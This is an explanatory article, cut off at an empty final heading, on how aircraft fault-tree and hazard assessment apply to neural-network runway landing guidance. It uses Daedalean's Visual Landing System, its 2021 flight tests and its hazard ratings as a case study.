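# Fault-Tree Analysis of Neural Networks in Aircraft Landing Guidance

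## What are failure conditions and fault trees in aircraft safety assessment?

Fault-tree analysis identifies which combinations of smaller events could cause an unwanted event and calculates how probable that event is. Aircraft makers use it to show regulators that a dangerous condition will be rare in proportion to the harm it would do. The calculation suits hardware faults, such as a drifting sensor, a corroded connector or a dead power supply, because they occur at measurable rates. A neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images of the runway can be wrong even when no part has failed. For example, it might place the aircraft thirty metres to the left of its true position while the camera and processor are working correctly.

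The main American guide to the ordinary method of aircraft safety assessment is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large transport aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The circular describes one acceptable way of complying with section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards. It is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply.

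The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. An error is a mistake by a pilot, a mechanic, or an engineer who wrote the wrong requirement or implemented the right one badly. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. A failure condition is the state of the aircraft, or of the people in and around it, that results from one or more failures or errors in a given phase of flight and given surroundings. For example, a blocked airspeed probe is a failure that could lead to the failure condition "the pilots see a wrong airspeed during take-off and do not know it." Other failures or errors could lead to the same condition.

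### The order of the assessment

Most of the industry follows two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. Both date from December 2023. They describe three assessments, which are done in sequence.

The functional hazard assessment comes first, before the design is settled. Analysts list the functions that the aircraft and each system must perform, without considering the equipment. For each phase of flight, they then ask what would happen if a function stopped or went wrong, and how bad that would be. For a function such as "guide the aircraft to the runway", one row of the table might read "guidance disappears and the crew knows", and another "guidance is wrong and the crew does not know".

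This table supplies the first safety requirements, the unwanted events for the later analyses, and the severity ratings that decide how strictly engineers must develop each function. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues point out in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that after a poor hazard assessment, a team can rigorously test and verify a system against the wrong requirements. They also find ARP4761A thin on method, because it specifies the table's columns and gives examples but offers little help in identifying the functions or tracing how a system interacts with its surroundings. For aircraft with more autonomy, they want the assessment to cover hazards that arise from disturbances when no failure is present, and a misread runway creates this kind of hazard.

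Analysts then test a proposed architecture in the preliminary system safety assessment. They put a serious failure condition from the table at the top of a fault tree and work down to the parts that could cause it. They then divide the permitted probability of that condition among those parts. This produces requirements, such as a maximum failure rate for a sensor or separate power supplies for two channels.

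Once the design is final, the system safety assessment checks it against those requirements. It reuses the same fault tree with failure rates for the actual equipment, and the total at the top of the tree has to meet the objective. The FAA draws the process as a V, with evaluation of preliminary designs down the left side and of final designs up the right. Matching assessments of the whole aircraft catch combinations of failures that no single system's team would see.

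Only some of the failure conditions in the hazard table need a fault tree. For minor conditions, the FAA usually accepts a review of the design and its installation. For major ones, it may accept a qualitative argument or a good service record on similar equipment. For the two most severe classes, it expects a detailed and normally quantitative analysis, except when the design is very simple or very familiar.

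### Severity and permitted probability

The severity scale for large aeroplanes has five classes. For each class above minor, the permitted probability is a hundred times lower than for the class below it.

| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
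| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

The figures in the last column are quantitative safety objectives. The word "about" allows for failure-rate data, which are seldom precise. The FAA may accept a result up to twice the figure for a major condition and up to three times the figure for the two classes above it. The American rule added the hazardous class only in 2024, while European regulators had kept it all along.

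An average per flight hour could understate the risk from a system that matters for only a few minutes of each flight. A fault that can do harm only during landing would look very rare if the analyst spread its probability over eight hours of cruise. For a condition that belongs to one phase of flight, the FAA applies the probability objective per flight. The analyst converts the result to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, whatever the flight's real length. A hazardous condition that can arise only on landing therefore has to stay near 10⁻⁷ per landing.

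The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards from the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour in total. Adding up every hazard on an aeroplane to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. Both the accident estimate and the assumed number of conditions were rough. The figure has served well, but the FAA does not rely on it alone. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ proves little if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and the figures cover only hazards that are "statistically controllable".

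The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) relaxes the probability limits for small aeroplanes, allowing smaller classes a higher probability of failure for the same severity. Regulators had at first applied the large-aeroplane standards, which demanded far lower failure probabilities than the safety record of small aircraft had ever shown. Meeting those standards was expensive, which kept useful equipment out of small cockpits. The argument for relaxing them was that a safety aid installed in many aeroplanes would prevent more accidents than its extra malfunctions would cause. The present rule for small aeroplanes, *Equipment, systems, and installations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same probability terms as the large-aeroplane rule, from "remote" to "extremely improbable", but omits one important requirement.

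That requirement is the single-failure rule. On a large aeroplane, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is, so the designer has to assume that it happens. Even if someone could prove that a part had a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour, it would still need a backup or some other protection if the aircraft could not survive without it. The FAA allows an exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that a failure mode would not occur, but it forbids using probabilities to argue for that exception. It also counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent of one another.

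### Gates, basic events and cut sets

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top and gates below it. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events beneath it happens, while an AND gate requires all of them. The branches end at basic events, which are causes that the analyst does not break down further and can often assign a probability to.

Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure an aircraft's height above the runway, and a display shows the average of their readings. A comparator blanks the display when the readings disagree. The top event is "the display shows a wrong height and nothing warns the crew". The example covers only hardware failures, and its numbers are invented.

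Each sensor starts to give wrong readings at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the flight lasts one hour. The comparator can fail silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 hours. On the last flight before a test, the probability that it has already failed is therefore about 10⁻⁶ × 100, or 10⁻⁴. (The exact probability is 1 − e^(−rate × time), which is almost the same when rate × time is small.) C denotes a failed comparator.

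The display misleads the crew if both sensors are wrong together, or if the comparator is dead and either sensor is wrong:

Top event = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A OR B))

The first bracket is pessimistic because it assumes that two wrong sensors always agree closely enough to pass the comparator's check. Multiplying out the expression gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. A, B and C together would also cause it, but that set is not minimal because any two of them suffice. For independent events, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, and an OR gate approximately adds them when they are small.

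| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability on the flight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A and C | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| B and C | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Any of the above | Sum | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the hazard assessment rated this condition hazardous, the design would meet its objective of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of almost fifty. Nearly all the risk comes from the two sets in the list that contain the comparator, so testing the comparator more often would reduce the risk a lot, while improving sensor B without improving sensor A would have little effect. If mechanics never tested the comparator during a working life of 50,000 hours, the probability of C would rise towards 0.05 and the total to about 10⁻⁶, ten times the objective.

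A dead comparator is a latent failure, meaning that it gives no sign when it occurs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, tightened the treatment of latent failures after they had contributed to accidents and incidents. The rule applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. Under the accompanying guidance, the hidden failure may have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and once it has happened, the remaining risk must be about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. If the wrong height had been catastrophic, the example's total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ would have been acceptable only because of the allowance of a factor of three. The example would still have failed the new limit on remaining risk, because with the comparator dead, the two sensors leave a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA rejects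 the same figure in one of its worked examples.

Every multiplication in the table assumes that the failures are independent, which the diagram does not guarantee. Suppose that ice can cover both sensors at once and shift both readings by the same amount, with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The comparator raises no alarm because the readings still agree. This common cause is a cut set with one member. It raises the total from 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷, and the design's redundancy does not protect against it. For a catastrophic condition, a shared failure of this kind, such as the loss of a power supply common to both sensors, would also break the single-failure rule.

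Analysts therefore look for common causes separately. They study which equipment is close together in each zone of the aircraft, which outside events, such as lightning or a burst tyre, could affect several parts at once, and which mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance two channels might share. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes the failure of a sensor that feeds more than one system.

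### Wrong output and no output

The FAA's definition of failure covers both loss of function, where the equipment stops doing its job, and malfunction, where it keeps operating but does its job incorrectly. The height display can fail in either way, and each type of failure needs its own fault tree.

The tree for "the display shows no height" has nearly the opposite structure. One wrong sensor is enough to cause this failure, because a working comparator detects the disagreement and blanks the display. A and B therefore sit under an OR gate and contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, before the analyst adds dead sensors and false alarms. Wrong height without warning had a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The comparator turns nearly all malfunctions into losses, about ten thousand for each malfunction that goes undetected. That is a good trade only if the crew can manage without the display.

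In *Safe and Optimal Techniques Enabling Recovery, Integrity, and Assurance*, Siu, Herencia-Zapana and colleagues apply the same distinction to a more realistic system, a shared aircraft computer that takes data from three sensors and accepts a value only when two of them match. They draw one tree for loss of function and another for what they call undetected erroneous data, because a single probability of "failure" for the whole computer would hide the difference. The loss tree represents the voting as the loss of two of the three sources, since after that no pair remains to compare. In the erroneous-data tree, the analyst has to account for the errors the vote would catch and for the checks that protect data on the network.

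### Development assurance, and why software has no failure rate

Even when its hardware works, the comparator could be unsafe because of a mistake in its logic. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing everything it does, but they can't do this for a complex device, either because nobody can list all its possible states or because there would be too many tests to run.

Regulators instead accept development assurance, which is planned, documented work meant to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The developers have to write down all the requirements, show that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work is stricter for more severe failure conditions. In the basic scheme, level A applies to catastrophic conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to those with no safety effect.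 Each function has a level (FDAL), and so does each item of hardware or software that helps carry it out (IDAL). The guidelines are DO-178 for airborne software and DO-254 for complex electronics.

So the severity of a failure condition sets both a required probability and a level, but conventional software has to meet only the level. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the software and electronics guidelines deliberately avoid any notion of failure probability, and that in practice only hardware has had to meet the quantitative objectives. Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first flight and produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, so a rate of random breakdowns describes it badly, and the sensible response is to find and remove it.

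A fault tree can still include software errors. Siu and colleagues reproduce a list of uses for fault trees from the 1996 edition of ARP4761, which includes showing the contribution of development errors by mixing quantitative and qualitative entries. A software error can thus appear in the tree with a level but no number. The total at the top therefore covers only hardware and assumes that the software is correct. In the height example, the total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ includes no allowance for a mistake in the comparator's program, and the only justification for leaving it out is the rigour of the program's development.

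Like ordinary software, a trained network that no longer learns in service is deterministic. As Pai notes, the same image will always produce the same output, so an error will recur every time that image appears. But a programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary software can compare the code with its requirement and correct it. Engineers train a network because the true relation between images and positions is usually unknown, so they cannot correct its errors in the same way. However careful its developers were, the network may produce wrong outputs for some images it was not trained on. Development assurance alone does not remove these errors, and specialists disagree about whether they should enter the fault tree as a probability.

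## How does a neural landing-guidance system work, and how can it go wrong?

The Visual Landing System is a prototype from the Swiss company Daedalean, which studied it with the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes its design, its test flights and part of its safety assessment. The system guides a small aircraft down to a runway much as a radio-based instrument landing system would, but needs no radio equipment on the ground. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera.

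The report considers two uses. In advisory use, a cockpit display shows the guidance to a pilot who can see the runway. In autonomous use, an autopilot follows the guidance without a pilot checking it. Both uses have the same operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings. The sun must be more than 5° above the horizon, and visibility must be at least 4 km. The aircraft must be between about 3.7 km and 560 m from the threshold (the near end of the runway), so something else has to guide the rest of the landing.

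### From image to guidance

The camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A neural network called the runway detector draws a box around every possible runway in each image. The tracker, which is ordinary software, then links the boxes from successive images into tracks by predicting where each box should move next. It offers a runway for selection only after several consecutive detections, and it drops a track after too many misses. Requiring more detections screens out stray detections but delays the guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that if the detector misses a runway in 5% of images and the tracker requires five consecutive detections, tracking starts after 5.84 images on average, or just under a second.

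After the pilot or the flight plan selects a runway, the software crops the image around it and resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six numbers from the crop. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's long edges would meet if extended. The left-right angle is the angle between those edges, and the bisector angle gives the direction of the line midway between them. An inclination angle accounts for the aircraft's bank, and the last number is the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the threshold.

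Six numbers are enough because the aircraft's pose relative to the runway also has six, three for position and three for orientation. But an image alone does not reveal scale, since a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away. The pose converter therefore takes the runway's width from a database and calculates the pose with a fixed formula.

Finally, a Kalman filter combines each new pose with a prediction based on earlier poses and a simple model of how an aircraft descends. It gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The system uses the filtered pose to calculate, as angles, how far the aircraft is above or below the intended glide path and how far left or right of the runway's centreline. The pilot or autopilot steers by these two deviations.

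Only the detector and the extractor are neural networks. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a similar division in a landing system from the company Xwing, where conventional subsystems limit and monitor the learned model's output.

Daedalean's six numbers fully determine the runway's outline, so the display can draw that outline over the camera image. If the drawn edges match the real ones and the database is correct, the pose must also be correct, however the network computed it. A pilot can make this comparison in advisory use, but in autonomous use there is no pilot to make it.

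### How the extractor estimates its own uncertainty

The extractor is an ensemble of four networks. Daedalean trained them in the same way but started each from different random values. Each network outputs the six estimates and another 21 numbers that describe how large the errors in those estimates are likely to be and how the errors vary together.

The ensemble estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, which each network estimates directly, comes from the image. For example, a distant runway covers few pixels and fog blurs its edges, so even a trained person could not measure it exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, for example because the training data contained too few images of a certain kind. The system estimates it from how much the four networks disagree, since they are more likely to give different answers for kinds of images they have learned too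 little about.

For any one of the six numbers, the system averages the four estimates and calculates the total uncertainty as follows:

Total variance = average of the four predicted variances + variance of the four estimates

Suppose the networks estimate the left-right angle as 19.6°, 20.0°, 20.0° and 20.4°, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The average is 20.0°, and the total variance is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.6°. On an unfamiliar image, they might estimate 17°, 19°, 21° and 23°. The average is still 20°, but the variance rises to 0.25 + 5 = 5.25 and the standard deviation to about 2.3°. (These figures are invented.)

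The method can't detect an error that all four networks share, because such an error causes no disagreement. The four have the same architecture and learned from the same images, so a gap in those images is a possible common cause. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to justify the assumption that the networks fail differently. In their data, the ensemble disagreed too much and overestimated its uncertainty. They had expected the opposite from such similar networks, and suspected that the models might be unstable.

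### Five categories of failure

Balduzzi and colleagues sort the system's failures into five categories.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| False positive | Before a runway is selected, the system tracks something that is not a runway |
| False negative | The system misses the target runway although it is in view and within the operating limits |
| Track interruption | The system loses a runway and finds it again; meanwhile it extrapolates the position, and soon stops giving guidance |
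| Acquisition delay | The system detects the runway but starts tracking it too late |
| Incorrect guidance | The system tracks the selected runway but reports the wrong pose |

False negatives, interruptions and delays leave the user without guidance, at least for a time. Incorrect guidance is a malfunction, as the FAA defines the term. A false positive is dangerous mainly because it can lead the pilot or the software to select the wrong target.

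Guidance counts as incorrect if its error exceeds the limit in the performance requirements or if the reported uncertainty does not account for the error. Suppose the requirements allow a sideways error of 10 m. Guidance with a 15 m error is incorrect even if the system reports a standard deviation of 10 m, which would make an error of that size unsurprising. An 8 m error is within the limit, but the guidance is still incorrect if the system reports a standard deviation of 1 m, because the true position is then eight standard deviations from the estimate. The definition does not specify how many standard deviations are too many, so a manufacturer would have to choose a number before anyone could test against it.

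The second condition matters because other parts of the system use the reported uncertainty. The Kalman filter's calculation, reduced to a single quantity such as height, is:

New estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance reported for the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 100 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the network's measurement converts to 106 m. If the reported standard deviation is 4 m, K is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the new estimate is 101.2 m. If the reported standard deviation is 1 m, K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 104.8 m. If the true height is 100 m, the error in the estimate is four times as large when the reported uncertainty is too small. The filter also assumes that measurement errors average zero and are independent from one image to the next, so it reduces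 jitter much better than it reduces persistent errors.

The definition does not cover cases where the wrong runway is selected. A system could give accurate guidance to that runway without meeting either condition.

Undetected erroneous guidance occurs when the guidance error exceeds the allowed limit and neither the crew nor another system receives a warning. This failure is much more serious in autonomous use than in advisory use.

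### Why position changes the effect of an error

An error in the six image numbers can move the calculated position a little or a lot, depending on where the aircraft is. Height provides a simple example. For a level aircraft lined up with the runway, the geometry gives approximately:

Height = runway width / (2 × tan(left-right angle / 2))

From 60 m above a runway 30 m wide, the two edges appear about 28° apart. If the network gets this angle wrong by 1°, the calculated height changes by about 2 m. From 300 m up, the edges appear less than 6° apart, and the same error changes the calculated height by roughly 50 m. A pilot at that height would probably struggle to see that the outline on the display was 1° too narrow.

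Balduzzi and colleagues carried out a fuller sensitivity analysis. They calculated how fast distance, height, glide path angle and sideways deviation change with each of the six numbers (mathematically, the derivatives of the pose converter's formula). They did this for positions between 500 m and 3 km from the runway, at least 60 m above it and up to 5° to either side. Most combinations were robust, but they found four exceptions:

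| Calculated quantity | Sensitive to errors in | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Left-right angle | Medium distance, far off to one side |
| Distance | Bisector angle | Medium distance, low altitude |
| Height | Left-right angle | Long distance, high altitude |
| Sideways deviation | Left-right angle | Far off to one side |

When the aircraft was within 1 km of the runway and in line with it, the estimates of distance, height and glide path angle were very robust. This is reassuring because the aircraft has the least room for error there. But an accuracy figure for the network alone, such as "within 1° on average", is not enough to establish how accurate the guidance will be.

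In the same report, Balduzzi and colleagues simulated the effect over whole approaches. They added random errors, drawn from the same distribution, to the six numbers on two approaches, each starting 3 km out. One was straight, with a 3° glide path. The other was steeper and swung about 200 m to the side twice. Before filtering, the errors produced fairly little noise in height and sideways deviation on the straight approach, but a great deal on the curved one. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers from both. However, the simulation drew an independent error for every image, which suits the filter, whereas the errors on recorded approaches tended to persist for several seconds.

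### The 2021 flight tests

Daedalean demonstrated the prototype in Florida on 31 March 2021, in a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing and two FAA members invited aboard as observers. The two flights included eighteen approaches, not counting the final landing of each flight. Only some of the runways had appeared in the training data.

| Flight and runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
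|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1, Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, with a temporary loss on two |
| Flight 1, Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Flight 2, Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all three, with distance and height slightly too low on the first |
| Flight 2, Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance started later as the light faded, but always more than 1.8 km out |

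Both times the system temporarily lost the runway, the pilot was deliberately turning hard to test it. The onboard computer was slow and could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software estimated where the runway had moved in the image, and this estimate was not good enough during sharp turns. The system found the runway again after a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, but they still want the safety assessment to include them.

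On two approaches to runway 12L at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the correct one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. During cruise between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with a marking at each end.

The guidance on the second flight was slightly wrong for a different reason. The runway width in the database was a little off, and for a given image, the calculated distance and height both scale with that width. If the width is 5% too small, both come out 5% too small. The glide path angle depends mainly on the ratio of height to distance, so it hardly changes. On the flight, it stayed within 0.3° of the GPS value even though the calculated distance and height were too low. A pilot watching only the glide path indicator would have had little chance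 of noticing the error.

The second flight continued past sunset. The FAA pilots reported that the system failed to detect the runway in the evening conditions, although they could see it themselves. The system did not start on the final landing, when the light was well below its operating limits.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures, but the evidence for its accuracy is limited. They compared its output with GPS positions that they assumed could be off by 10 m, so the flights could not reveal errors much smaller than that. They had also switched off the component that should recognise unfamiliar images, because it was unfinished. The failures they explain came from the slow computer, the detector or the database. None came from the runway extractor misjudging its six numbers, so the flights provide little information about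 how often it makes that mistake.

These results come from a prototype that was still in development in 2021. The FAA published the report in May 2022. Daedalean then intended the system to assist pilots, with full autonomy as a later goal, according to *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, a company announcement reprinted by Future Transport News. Avionics News (2023) reported that the avionics manufacturer Honeywell had agreed to joint testing with Daedalean, including work on autonomous landing, and that Honeywell's venture arm had invested in the company. An undated Flightradar24 profile, *Daedalean’s plan for an AI pilot*, described the company's first product as nearing certification, so Daedalean had no certified product at that point.

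### Solving for position from points on the runway

Daedalean considered locating the runway's four corners but decided not to rely on them alone. Trees or weather can hide a corner, and a small error in placing one can cause a large error in the estimated height. The design in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses keypoints, which are corners and other runway features whose real coordinates are known in advance.

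For each keypoint, the network produces a coarse grid of scores over the image and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The estimated location is the weighted average of the grid positions. If columns 4, 5 and 6 have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the keypoint's horizontal position is 5.2, which is more precise than the grid. But if two places in the image look equally like the keypoint, the estimate falls between them, where there is no keypoint.

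The network also estimates a standard deviation for each coordinate. A conventional solver then searches for the pose that best explains all the points, by minimising this sum over every coordinate:

Sum of ((position expected from the pose − position measured) / standard deviation)²

Uncertain points therefore count for less. The main difference from Daedalean's design is that the calculation now has more information than it needs. In the older design, six numbers determine six unknowns, so even a badly misread image usually converts into an exact pose, and nothing in the calculation suggests a problem. Four corners provide eight coordinates for the same six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no pose fits all eight coordinates, and the size of the mismatch can serve as a warning. If it shifts all the corners as a real change of position would, the pose will fit well but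 still be wrong.

Valentin and colleagues note that at low altitudes, the newer design's pose estimate becomes sensitive to small errors in the measured points. They also warn that on images unlike its training data, the network may output a very small uncertainty for a location that is badly wrong. They tested the design on a dataset of runway images, not in flight, so its results cannot be compared directly with Daedalean's.

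## How serious is wrong guidance that nobody notices?

In their functional hazard assessment of the Visual Landing System, Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected erroneous guidance as major in advisory use and catastrophic in autonomous use. They divide the system's functions into detecting a runway, providing guidance to land on it, and monitoring the system's own health. They define each failure condition of the guidance function by whether the guidance is lost or wrong and whether anyone receives a warning.

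| Failure condition | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor (FC1-2-1) | Minor (FC2-2-1) |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor (FC1-2-2) | Hazardous (FC2-2-2) |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor (FC1-2-3) | Minor (FC2-2-3) |
| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major (FC1-2-4) | Catastrophic (FC2-2-4) |
| Monitoring lost | Major (FC1-3-1) | Catastrophic (FC2-3-1) |
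| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor (FC1-3-2) | Minor (FC2-3-2) |

In advisory use, a loss of guidance is minor even without a warning, because the pilot can see that the display shows no guidance and lands by eye with slightly more work. In autonomous use, nobody is watching a display. The autopilot reverts to holding its attitude or altitude, and a higher-level system has to infer from this that guidance has been lost. Balduzzi and colleagues rate this case hazardous because it greatly reduces the safety margin.

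Wrong guidance with a warning is rated minor in both uses because the pilot or aircraft can treat it as a loss of guidance. The pilot lands by eye, while the autonomous aircraft lands by another method or goes around (abandons the approach and climbs away). The ratings for the autonomous aircraft depend on another landing method being available. But the same report's concept of operations is based on an airfield with no instrument landing system and no lights beside the runway to show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. An aircraft that relies on its camera at such an airfield would need another landing system on board, or enough fuel to reach a better-equipped airfield, for the loss to be minor.

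Loss of the monitoring function gets the same ratings as undetected wrong guidance. This is pessimistic because a failed monitor, like the failed comparator in the height display, does harm only if something else fails too. Balduzzi and colleagues reason that without the monitor, a pilot would discover a fault only by looking outside or checking other instruments, and an autonomous aircraft could fly into the ground, but both outcomes also require the guidance to be wrong.

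In their tables, Balduzzi and colleagues rate every failure of the runway detection function as minor. In advisory use, these failures include a false positive, because the display shows the crew a small picture of the detected object and they can see that it doesn't match the real runway. The table for autonomous use has no row for a false positive, although there is no crew to check the picture. Autonomous use is outside the scope of their study and included only as an example, so this gap is left for a later assessment to fill. For simplicity, they also don't rate each failure separately for each phase of flight.

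### The same error with and without a pilot

The camera, networks and pose calculation are the same in both uses, so if the extractor misreads the runway's edges and places the aircraft 30 m too high, the error is the same whether the result goes to a display or to an autopilot. The ratings differ because the analysts make different assumptions about safeguards outside the guidance system. For advisory use, they assume daylight, good visibility and a pilot looking out. For undetected wrong guidance in autonomous use, they assume nobody and nothing else is checking, and note that only an independent monitor or cross-check could make the condition less critical.

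A more accurate network would make wrong guidance rarer, but it would leave both ratings unchanged, because severity describes what happens once the guidance is wrong.

According to Mbaye and colleagues, when the pilot of a conventional aircraft fails to notice and avoid an outside danger, investigators call it human error, and the remedy is pilot training and qualification. As aircraft become more autonomous, noticing and avoiding the danger becomes the system's job, and a failure to do so becomes a design fault. They want hazard assessments to rate severity separately for partial and full autonomy and for different surroundings. For example, losing an unmanned aircraft over a city is worse than losing it over open country.

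The tables leave out a common arrangement between the two uses, in which an autopilot follows the guidance while a pilot watches. In *Information and Material for Guidance in the Application of the Standards*, a text with pages dated 1996, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, notes that operators encourage routine automatic approaches when the crew can monitor progress visually. The pilot still provides a check, but has to notice the error and then take control, whereas a pilot who uses the guidance as advice already has control and only has to stop following the display.

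### How much is the pilot's check worth?

Balduzzi and colleagues describe undetected wrong guidance in advisory use in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The guidance "seems correct to the crew", but the crew "will detect the erratic behaviour by visual confirmation" and correct the approach. Both could be true if the display looks plausible until the pilot looks outside. But "erratic" describes guidance that jumps about, so the word doesn't fit a steady error.

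Their reason for the major rating is also odd. They cite a "large reduction of safety margins", which is almost exactly their reason for rating an undetected loss in autonomous use as hazardous. For the other condition rated major, the loss of monitoring, they write "significant reduction", the usual wording for that class. Either they worded the reason loosely or they rated the condition one class too low.

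The rating relies heavily on the pilot. On the scale for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic condition has to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. If undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic without a pilot and only major with one, this implies that no more than about one case in 10,000 would end in disaster with a pilot present. (The gap is smaller under the relaxed limits for small aeroplanes.) The pilot does not have to account for the whole factor of 10,000, because many undetected errors are harmless. If one undetected error in 100 would cause a crash without the pilot's intervention, the pilot has to catch 99 out of every 100 errors. If half of them would, the pilot can miss only one in 5,000.

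Whether a pilot could do this depends on the error and the conditions. Three cases, all within the system's operating limits, show how much the answer can vary.

**Haze.** The limits allow guidance to begin 3.7 km from the runway in visibility of just over 4 km. At that distance, a runway 30 m wide is less than half a degree across, about as wide as the full moon. If the runway is 1,200 m long, its far end is 4.9 km away and may be invisible. The pilot then has only a faint, shortened shape to compare with the outline on the display. Haze also blurs the runway in the camera image, so the network is more likely to be wrong when the pilot is less able to notice. The check gets easier as the aircraft approaches, but at 90 knots a small aircraft takes only 68 seconds to fly from 3.7 km to 560 m, where guidance ends.

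At Vero Beach, the prototype twice failed to settle on runway 12L and withheld guidance. That runway is 23 m wide, and its parallel, 12R, is 32 m wide. If the system had tracked 12R while using the database entry for 12L, its distance and height estimates would have been 28% too low. The outline on the display would still have fitted the runway in the image, because the network would have located 12R correctly in the image. A pilot who checked only the outline would have missed the error. To catch it, the pilot would have had to notice that the outline was on the wrong runway, perhaps from the number painted on it or from the position of the other runway.

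**A small bias in the glide path.** The database also holds the slope of each runway, which the system uses to correct the height and the glide path. A 0.5° error in the slope would shift the glide path by about the same amount. On a 1,200 m runway, an error of only about 10 m in the height difference between the two ends would cause this. The outline would again fit, because the system applies the correction after the network has read the image. The pilot would see a steady display with the indicators centred, but an aircraft on a 2.5° path instead of a 3° one is 33 m too low at 3.7 km and 5 m too low at 560 m. The pilot could probably land normally without noticing over flat ground in daylight, but being 33 m too low could matter over a wooded ridge. An autonomous aircraft would pass the error on to whatever guides the rest of the landing.

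The major rating seems reasonable for the glide path bias over flat ground, where the pilot's check may fail but little harm would result. It is hardest to defend for the parallel runway, because the display gives the pilot false reassurance and another aircraft may be using that runway.

Balduzzi and colleagues give no figure for how often pilots catch plausible but wrong guidance, and they leave the evidence for their ratings outside the scope of the tables. Their flight tests do not provide that figure either, because the tests did not involve feeding pilots false guidance and counting how often they noticed. The FAA observers' task was to judge whether the outline matched the runway and whether the guidance was reasonable, so they were probably more alert to errors than a pilot on an ordinary flight.

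The FAA asks for such evidence elsewhere. Its circular on low-visibility equipment, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, covers displays that help a pilot stay on the runway centreline during take-off. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the crew can immediately detect and deal with failures the display does not announce. These failures should typically surprise the test pilot, and the wider performance tests have to include pilots with different levels of experience. The safety analysis has to list any crew actions it relies on, and the list should agree with the test results. A similar trial of advisory landing guidance could include steady errors and wrong runways as well as obvious jumps. It would replace the assumption about the pilot with a measured miss rate, although a few dozen approaches could not show that pilots miss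 only one error in 5,000.

### Integrity and continuity in conventional landing aids

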